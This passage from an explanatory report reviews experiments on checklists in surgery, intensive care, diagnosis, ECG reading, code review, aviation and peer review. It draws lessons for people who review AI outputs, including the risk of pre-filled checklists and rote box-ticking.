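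| Simulated crises | Randomised scenarios, 17 teams | Life-saving steps missed | 23% | 6% |

The gap in deaths between the two groups of Brazilian units disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26), where 1 means no difference.

The simulation had no real patients, so it measured only compliance, meaning whether teams carried out the right steps. The Brazilian trial suggests that better compliance does not always lead to better outcomes. Units with the programme improved at some of the practices it targeted, such as using gentler ventilator settings and avoiding heavy sedation, but patients died at about the same rate as in units without it.

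### Why the surgical results differ

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of a checklist from anything else that changed at the same time. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem. Urbach and colleagues add that some hospitals will improve by chance after adopting a checklist, and that those hospitals are more likely to publish their results. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more. But study design can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because the Ontario researchers also compared before with after, and the Norwegian trial found a large benefit with a stronger design.

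The Ontario patients were at lower risk to begin with, so there were fewer complications for a checklist to prevent. About 61% of their operations were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study, and a fifth were eye operations. However, complications did not fall significantly among Ontario's inpatients either. The study was also large enough to show that a big effect was unlikely. Its confidence intervals include reductions of at most 20% in the odds of death and 10% in the odds of a complication, far less than the eight hospitals reported.

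Another explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without really using the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. In an editorial on the study, Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such near-perfect figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use might explain their result, and cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory but fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% when teams completed the list and rose by 57% when they did not use it at all. Those changes can't all be due to the checklist, since teams probably skip it most often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

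The Norwegian trial has a similar problem. After the checklist was introduced, the complication rate was 11.5% in operations where teams completed all three parts and 12.4% in all operations. These figures imply a rate of about 15% in the 820 operations where teams used the checklist partly or not at all, still well below the 19.9% before its introduction. Something besides completing the checklist must have lowered the rate. One possibility is a change in the mix of patients, since orthopaedic operations, which carry far less risk than heart surgery, made up 33% of the comparison group and 55% of the checklist group. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency and several other factors, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist. But the trial randomised only five specialties, so the result depends heavily on that adjustment.

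In a response published by Longwoods, some people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada rejected the Ontario study's methods and conclusions, and worried that the study would do patients a disservice. They were well placed to know how hospitals used the checklist, but they also had a stake in its success.

Local adaptation may matter too. The eight hospitals adjusted the checklist to fit their own routines, and each learned from the baseline data where its care was weakest. Three changed where staff gave antibiotics, because patients often waited a long time between the ward and the operating room. Across all eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. In Ontario, 79 of the 92 hospitals that supplied their checklist used a standard national version. The nine with customised lists did not do noticeably better, but nine hospitals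 are too few to show whether customising helps.

Two hospitals in the 2009 study illustrate different ways a checklist might work. At one, the share of patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist items probably had a direct effect there. At the other, teams carried out all six measured safety steps in 94.1% of operations before the checklist and 94.2% after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

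Better teamwork could explain the second case. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, and the checklist required everyone to introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong. Urbach and colleagues point out that most other studies with large benefits had combined the checklist with team training or had used a much longer one that covered the whole hospital stay. However, Haugen and colleagues found no improvement in safety culture in Norway, although teams felt better able to handle complex situations. Staff in the Brazilian units thought that teamwork had improved, but this did not save lives. AHRQ PSNet (2017), a US government site on patient safety, concludes from such mixed results that successful programmes depend on many factors besides the checklist.

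### Lists of possible diagnoses

Trials of judgement checklists are smaller, but they measure something close to a reviewer's accuracy. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021), 90 medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. An actor played the patients on video, and students could look at the results of up to 30 tests for each one. The researchers randomly assigned some students to work without help and others to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The rest received the same instruction plus a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right answer for three of the six patients.

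| | No help | Instruction only | List without the right diagnosis | List with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Average time per patient | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 28 s | 4 min 20 s | 3 min 52 s |
| Average confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |

This design includes most of the four-group experiment that AI evaluation needs. The instruction alone brought no significant gain, so the benefit came from the list's contents. This supports the view that a checklist's usefulness depends on its criteria.

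The drop from 49% to 43% was not significant, so the trial doesn't prove that an incomplete list does harm, but it does show that such a list can slow people down without any benefit. Students given the incomplete list took over a minute longer per patient than those without help, although they looked at about the same number of tests. They were also about ten points more confident, even though the researchers had told them that the right diagnosis might not be on the list. A person reviewing AI outputs with an incomplete checklist might likewise defend a wrong verdict more firmly than someone with no checklist.

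How often a list needs to contain the right answer depends on what it replaces. If it does so for a share $k$ of patients, the students' results imply that

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75k + 0.43(1-k)$$

This exceeds the 49% for unaided students when $k$ is above about 0.19, and the 53% for students given only the instruction when $k$ is above about 0.31. A list could therefore be wrong more often than right and still help on average. These thresholds are rough because each of the two list conditions had only 87 cases. Students might also learn to ignore a list that was usually wrong.

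A list of diagnoses has an advantage over most AI checklists because it contains the answer. A student who would never have thought of a rare heart rhythm can recognise it among 17 options. An AI checklist comes closest to this when an item names a specific fault, such as an invented phone number.

### Lists for reading ECGs

Lists of features to check are more like most AI checklists. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), 16 trainee cardiologists interpreted 12 difficult ECGs and then checked their own interpretations. They were told simply to check silently for half of the ECGs, and to check six features in turn for the other half, including heart rate, rhythm and signs of poor blood supply. Two experts had agreed on the correct interpretation of every ECG, so the reference labels did not depend on the list.

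The trainees made an average of 1.5 errors per ECG. They corrected an average of 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 with the plain instruction. They also spent an average of 32 seconds checking with the checklist, compared with 21 seconds with the plain instruction, and Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time could account for the whole benefit. If corrections rose in proportion to time, 32 seconds of plain checking would have fixed only about 0.06 errors per ECG. But trainees may notice some errors only after a longer look, so the experiment would have needed equal checking times to settle the question.

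Eye tracking showed that, with the checklist, the trainees looked at 65% of the 12 sections of the recording, compared with 55% without it, and examined individual sections more closely. The list appears to have widened their search, whereas critics of machine-made aids fear the opposite. Most of the errors still remained, since the reduction of 0.27 is less than a fifth of 1.5.

The same researchers had earlier tested doctors who examined a simulated patient's heart and then reviewed their diagnosis with a checklist. The doctors corrected up to 10% of their errors, but only when they could examine the patient again instead of relying on their memory of the first examination. A checklist may therefore do little for a person reviewing an AI output who has already closed it and answers the items from a general impression.

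A recent trial had a less favourable result. Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, randomly assigned 31 paediatricians in Spain's Balearic Islands to check ten children's ECGs for signs of a risk of sudden death, with or without a ten-item checklist. Paediatricians with the checklist caught 72.5% of the dangerous recordings, compared with 79.2% without it, and correctly cleared 83.3% of the others, compared with 79.8%. Neither difference was significant, and the checklist did not improve decisions about whether to refer a child to a specialist.

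The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or harm. They suggest that a checklist can't make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. The trainee cardiologists could already interpret each feature and needed only to look again, whereas a general paediatrician may not recognise an abnormal wave even when an item points to it. The list included teaching material, with possible diagnoses next to each item and notes on some of them, but this was not enough.

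The list's design may also have affected the results. A yes to the first item, whether the heart's upper and lower chambers beat in step, is reassuring, while a yes to any of the other nine signals a possible problem. This inconsistency could have caused confusion. No item mentioned frequent extra heartbeats, an apparent omission, since one of the five dangerous recordings showed them. The trial can't show whether either flaw made a difference.

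Reviews of the wider research reach no firm conclusion. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019), a systematic review, covers four studies of checklists. One in emergency care concluded that lists could prevent errors by suggesting more possibilities, two in cardiology found better accuracy, and one that used a list of symptoms found no difference from usual care. The two cardiology studies appear to be earlier experiments by Sibbald and colleagues. If so, much of the favourable evidence comes from one research group. Kämmer and colleagues describe the evidence on diagnostic checklists as scarce and contradictory. They report that general lists with instructions to pause or consider alternatives have not substantially reduced errors, while lists for a particular symptom have helped with difficult cases.

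### Lists that adapt to the patient

The checklists in these trials were the same for every patient with a given problem. A generated checklist is more like one that software adapts to each patient. Kämmer and colleagues propose such a checklist for diagnosis, which would update its suggestions as each test result came in. It could be shorter than their list of 17 diagnoses and therefore quicker to use.

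They did not test this idea, but their results suggest how much it might help. If a fixed list contained the right diagnosis for half of all patients, the formula above gives an accuracy of 59%. If an adaptive list raised that share to 80%, accuracy would be about 69%. This assumes that students would use both lists in the same way, and that the software would not drop the right diagnosis after a misleading test result.

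Adapting a checklist to the case also makes it more like a pre-filled judgement, as happens when a model writes a checklist after seeing the output. Kämmer and colleagues cite research in which a computer's interpretation of an ECG made doctors more accurate when it was right and could make them less accurate when it was wrong. A list narrowed to two or three likely diagnoses could influence doctors in much the same way.

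### What applies to reviewing AI outputs

The ECG experiment suggests that a generated checklist could help after an unaided first pass, if reviewers return to the output and check each item against the text. This is most likely to work when reviewers know the subject but may have overlooked something. It should work less well for reviewers who wouldn't recognise the fault even if they saw it, and who may need a source or an expert instead.

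A checklist also depends on knowing in advance what to check. Cardiologists can use the same six features for every ECG, but Sibbald and colleagues warn that their approach is a poor fit for a patient who complains of general fatigue, since nobody can predict which details will matter. Some AI outputs have predictable requirements, such as a notice that must state a date and a time, but what matters in a piece of business advice is harder to predict. For such cases, the researchers suggest that doctors instead ask themselves what they would expect to see if their diagnosis were right, and what suggests another explanation. A person reviewing an AI output could do the same with a provisional verdict, but these open questions would not fit a yes/no list.

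The large benefits in surgery are less likely to carry over to reviewing AI outputs. A checklist can help an operating team by making people talk to one another, whereas most reviewers of AI outputs work alone. Surgical teams also use the same checklist at every operation, so they can learn it and hospitals can study its effects on thousands of patients. A generated checklist may be new to the reviewer every time. That makes it slower to use and nearly impossible to test in the same way, although unfamiliar questions might be harder to tick without thinking.

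Ticking boxes without doing the checks is as much of a danger in AI review as in surgery. A company can easily record that its reviewers completed a required checklist, but near-perfect completion may bring no benefit, as with surgical checklists in Ontario. The company would learn more by adding outputs with known faults to the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

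## What checklist experiments in software review, aviation and peer review show

Code review is probably the established job most like reviewing AI outputs. A developer reads somebody else's changes to a program and looks for faults, usually alone and without knowing whether there are any. Software researchers have run something close to the four-group experiment that AI evaluation needs. Pilots and scientific peer reviewers use checklists for different work, but experiments in those fields show what people do when a machine ticks off checklist items for them and what happens to the faults they report.

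### A security instruction and two checklists

In an online experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022, *Less is More*) had 150 developers review 160 lines of Java code for registering users of a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that is no longer secure.

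Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another read that the researchers were interested in security issues, along with a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction plus a checklist, one general and one tailored, and answered yes, no or irrelevant to each item. The general checklist had 22 items adapted from the 78 in a guide by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security. The tailored checklist had only the seven items relevant to this code. Both lists covered both flaws.

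| | No special instructions | Security instruction | Instruction and general checklist | Instruction and tailored checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 33 | 41 | 35 | 41 |
| Found the logged password | 3% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Found the weak algorithm | 21% | 61% | 57% | 68% |

The instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist significantly improved on it. Braz and colleagues say that developers who had the instruction were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. Averaged over the two flaws, developers without the instruction found 12% and the other three groups together found 54%, about four and a half times as many.

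Braz and colleagues wrote the tailored checklist by hand to simulate one that software might one day generate for each code change. Because they knew exactly what was wrong with the code, their checklist was close to the best that a generated one could be. A model would not know the flaws in advance, although it might find them if it could see the code.

The experiment could still have missed a moderate benefit. With 41 developers in each group, the difference between the tailored checklist and the plain instruction has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for either flaw. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it, and those who disliked working through a list may have been more likely to quit. Braz and colleagues counted only the planted flaws that developers found, so the results don't show whether the lists caused more false alarms.

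The instruction named a kind of fault that many people weren't looking for. One developer who didn't receive it had been concentrating on the code's structure and readability, and three others did not think finding the weak algorithm was their responsibility. The instruction was in effect a rubric with a single criterion. Kämmer and colleagues, by contrast, gave medical students an instruction that didn't specify what to look for, and it brought no significant gain. One sentence telling a reviewer of a shop's chatbot to check that refund policies are current might therefore help as much as a full checklist.

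The developers' explanations suggest why the lists added so little. Of the 76 who had a list, 32 considered it helpful, and some went back to the logging code after reading the relevant item. But others had already found the flaws, and a few read the list only after their review or ignored it. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason for missing the weak algorithm. One developer had noticed MD5 and thought it was a good choice, and so would have confidently answered yes to a question about whether the algorithm was secure.

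A more specific item, such as "Does the code avoid MD5, which attackers can break?", would have given that developer the missing fact. Language models can supply many such facts, which may be the best reason to expect more from a generated checklist than from the lists in this experiment. But an item this specific would carry some of the risks of a pre-filled judgement, like the item that supplied the derivative of $2x^2 + 5x$.

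### Step-by-step guidance

A checklist might also help by reducing cognitive load, the amount of working memory a task uses. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* with 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India, and included 67 of them in the analysis. Each developer reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor.

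One group of developers worked without a checklist. A second had an 18-item checklist, which the researchers had drawn from lists published by Microsoft. A third had a guided version of the same checklist, which took them through the items one at a time for each part of the program, highlighted the relevant code, and required them to mark each item as checked before continuing. Every defect related to at least one item, but no item revealed a defect.

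| | No checklist | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change (3 defects) | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, large change A (9 defects) | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, large change B (10 defects) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Average time for all three reviews | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The guided checklist did best on the small change, but its users found only 20% of the three defects, or 0.6 defects per developer. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for cognitive load, stress, review time and hours already worked that day. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with large change B, though its users still found an average of less than half a defect each. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that they can't establish a strong relationship between guidance and performance.

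The developers found so few defects that the experiment could hardly have shown a large difference between the groups. More than 70% of them did not regularly review code, and they answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions about the large changes. Like the paediatricians who checked children's ECGs, they may have lacked knowledge that a checklist can't supply.

The results on cognitive load suggest that a checklist shouldn't be judged by how easy it makes the work feel. On large change B, developers rated the load at 4.7 out of 7 with the ordinary checklist and 5.3 without one. But on the small change, those who reported a higher load found more defects, perhaps because beginners have to make an effort to find anything. The researchers also suspect that the guided checklist left developers too little freedom to review in their own way. Software that made people answer every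 item for every paragraph of an AI output could have the same drawback.

### Older comparisons of reading methods

Before these experiments, researchers had mostly studied checklists in formal inspections, which are more structured than the reviews most companies use now. They usually compared a checklist with ad hoc reading, in which reviewers use whatever approach they like. The results, which Braz and colleagues summarise, are mixed. In one study, students with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms. Another study with students found no significant difference in efficiency, and two studies of software requirements inspections found no significant difference in the number of defects reviewers found.

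Other researchers gave reviewers a procedure, such as an order in which to read the code, instead of a list of things to look for. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite two studies in which such procedures worked better than checklists. They also cite two that did not support this, one of which suggested that reviewers accept checklists more readily.

The order in which people read can affect what they find. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed five files, two of which contained a planted bug. The odds of finding one of the bugs were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first, though order made no difference for the other bug. A checklist could reduce this effect if each item sent reviewers back through the whole output. But reviewers might also give less attention to the last items on a long list, as they did to the last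 file.

### How pilots use checklists

Cockpit checklists, like surgical ones, are mostly action checklists. According to the FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, they were originally meant to help pilots remember important tasks. Pilots are especially likely to forget something before a flight, when they may discover a malfunction just as the fuel and catering arrive.

On routine flights, many crews use a procedure called flow and check. The pilots first set the controls from memory in a fixed pattern, the flow, and then use the checklist to confirm the settings. The nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation calls this kind of checklist a verification list. In an emergency, the crew instead follows a checklist of actions for the particular problem, such as an engine fire.

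Flow and check resembles reviewing an AI output unaided and then using a checklist. Berman and Dismukes (2010) report 194 deviations from proper checklist use at three airlines. In 48 of them, the crew performed flow and check incorrectly, for instance because one or both pilots skipped the flow or did only part of it. When pilots skip the flow, the checklist becomes the only safeguard instead of the second of two. Reviewers who know that a checklist is coming might likewise hurry through their first reading.

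Pilots also run the same lists so often that they can say the words without looking at the controls. Another article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes a pilot who answered "set" when the flaps weren't set. Generated checklists should be less prone to this because they vary, but if every list includes items on tone and clarity, reviewers may soon answer those automatically.

### Checklists that complete themselves

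Electronic checklists can prevent some of these errors. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, argues that they reduce or eliminate mistakes such as skipping an item or a whole list. Boorman worked for Boeing, which makes aircraft with electronic checklists, but the claim is plausible because the software keeps track of unfinished items.

Some electronic checklists use sensors to detect whether the crew has completed an item. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared two electronic versions with a paper checklist in a flight simulator at NASA. Twelve airline crews flew a routine trip of four short flights. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other marked items complete automatically. They report evidence of a possible drawback to the automatic version, which duplicated the crew's monitoring as well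 as their actions.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared paper and electronic checklists in a simulation in which crews had to deal with a possible engine shutdown. Their results suggest that when a checklist displays the state of the aircraft, crews rely on that display and gather less information from the aircraft's own systems. Mosier and colleagues warn that this could lead to dangerous errors.

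A checklist that marks its own items complete makes the judgement before the reviewer does, so these results are a reason to give reviewers questions without a model's answers. Similarly, the developers who were given a code review by ChatGPT tended to comment on the same places it did. Pre-filled answers are probably more dangerous with AI outputs than in a cockpit, because a sensor can usually detect whether a switch is in the right position, but a model can easily be wrong about whether a summary captures the key points.

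But withholding the answers would not solve the whole problem. Mosier and colleagues also had some crews carry out the steps from memory, and concluded that this discouraged information gathering too. A reviewer who knows a checklist by heart may stop looking closely, even if no machine has filled it in.

Pilots also work in crews. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, used the NASA simulator study to examine how crews worked together and found that differences in cockpit design affected how pilots interacted with each other as well as with the aircraft. Segal argues that pilots learn a great deal from watching their colleagues. A captain may be able to see that the first officer has answered a checklist item without looking at the instrument, but nobody is likely to notice when a person reviewing AI outputs alone answers an item without checking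 the output.

### Reminders to peer reviewers

Peer reviewers advise a journal on whether to publish a scientific manuscript and what the authors should change. For medical trials, reporting guidelines list the information that a paper must include, such as the main outcome and the planned number of participants, but authors often leave some of it out. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a short list would help reviewers catch these omissions.

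Researchers ran two randomised trials with seven medical and scientific journals. One covered 510 manuscripts reporting the results of medical trials, and the other covered about 245 protocols, which are plans for such trials. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed the reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report poorly. The email briefly described each item and told the reviewers to ask for anything missing.

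The reminder did not significantly improve the published papers. In papers on trial results, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers received the reminder and 66.6% when they did not. In protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about eight percentage points for results papers and six for protocols.

But the list did change what the reviewers wrote. For *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025) read the reviews of 533 of these manuscripts. With the reminder, at least one reviewer asked for clarification on an average of 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% without it. The 8.0-point difference fell to 4.2 points among manuscripts that the journals later published, and to 2.6 when Ramirez and colleagues counted only the requests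 that authors had adequately addressed. Authors fixed only about 55% of the items that reviewers had criticised.

People who review AI outputs usually give a verdict themselves and don't depend on an author to act on it, so the rise in requests is more relevant to them than the lack of improvement in published papers. The rise shows that a short list can direct even busy experts' attention to particular faults. Their judgements may not have become more accurate, though, because some of the extra requests may have been for information already in the papers.

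Even with the list, reviewers asked for clarification on only 21.4% of the items in protocols, and almost 54% of the items were still inadequate in the protocols that were later published. Even if every request was justified, reviewers probably raised fewer than half of the gaps. This may be partly because the assessors counted an item as adequate only if all its parts were present, and reviewers may have thought some missing details too minor to mention.

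Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers with a heavy workload may not want another task, and that experts in a medical subject don't necessarily know the reporting guidelines better than the authors do. Some reviewers may also have overlooked the reminder, which came in a separate email. Speich and colleagues also cite a trial in which reviewers received the main outcome that the authors had registered before their study began. This did not make the outcomes in the published papers match the registered ones more often.

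Journals had more success when they brought in a specialist. Speich and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which completeness of reporting improved strongly after an additional specialist persistently checked manuscripts against the guidelines. One of them, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), randomly assigned 24 manuscripts to either this kind of check or the journal's usual process. The specialist may have achieved better results because of their knowledge, or because applying the guidelines was their only task.

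### How the experiments differ

| | Who wrote the list | Fit to the case | Who used it | How researchers knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | Researchers, from a public security guide | One general list, one tailored to the code | Mostly experienced developers, without practice on the list | They had planted the flaws |
| Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues | Researchers, from Microsoft's lists | Covered every known defect, among other things | Developers, mostly new to code review, after a short tutorial | They had planted some defects and already knew of the others |
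| Cockpit simulator studies | Aviation specialists | Made for the aircraft and the situation | Trained airline crews | They controlled the simulated aircraft |
| Speich and colleagues | Researchers, from reporting guidelines | Made for the type of manuscript | Subject experts, without training for the task | Two assessors checked each paper without knowing its group |

People wrote all of these lists, often by cutting down a longer published one. A model could instead select items from a list that experts had already approved, which would reduce the risk of badly chosen items but not of omissions. The shorter list may not be worth the effort, since Braz and colleagues found no significant gain from using seven items instead of 22. Selection might matter more with the full 78-item guide, which few reviewers would work through for every change.

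Training may explain some of the differences between fields. Practice with a checklist makes it faster to use, but also makes it easier to answer by rote, as the pilots did. Learning the subject doesn't have this drawback. That knowledge would have helped the developer who trusted MD5, and it probably helped the specialists who checked manuscripts for journals.

Researchers determined the right answers in a way that favored checklists in both software experiments and in the peer-review trials. Every planted or known defect in the software had a matching checklist item, and assessors scored the medical papers on the same ten items that reviewers had received. Leaving something out therefore couldn't count against a checklist. Even so, the checklists brought little or no measurable benefit, apart from the extra requests from peer reviewers.

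For the same reason, these experiments can't show whether a checklist makes people overlook faults it doesn't mention. The earlier experiment with existing review comments is some evidence that it doesn't, because, as Fregnan and colleagues point out, a comment about one type of bug did not make developers miss other types. But that experiment gave developers only a single comment, and a long checklist takes much more of a reviewer's time.
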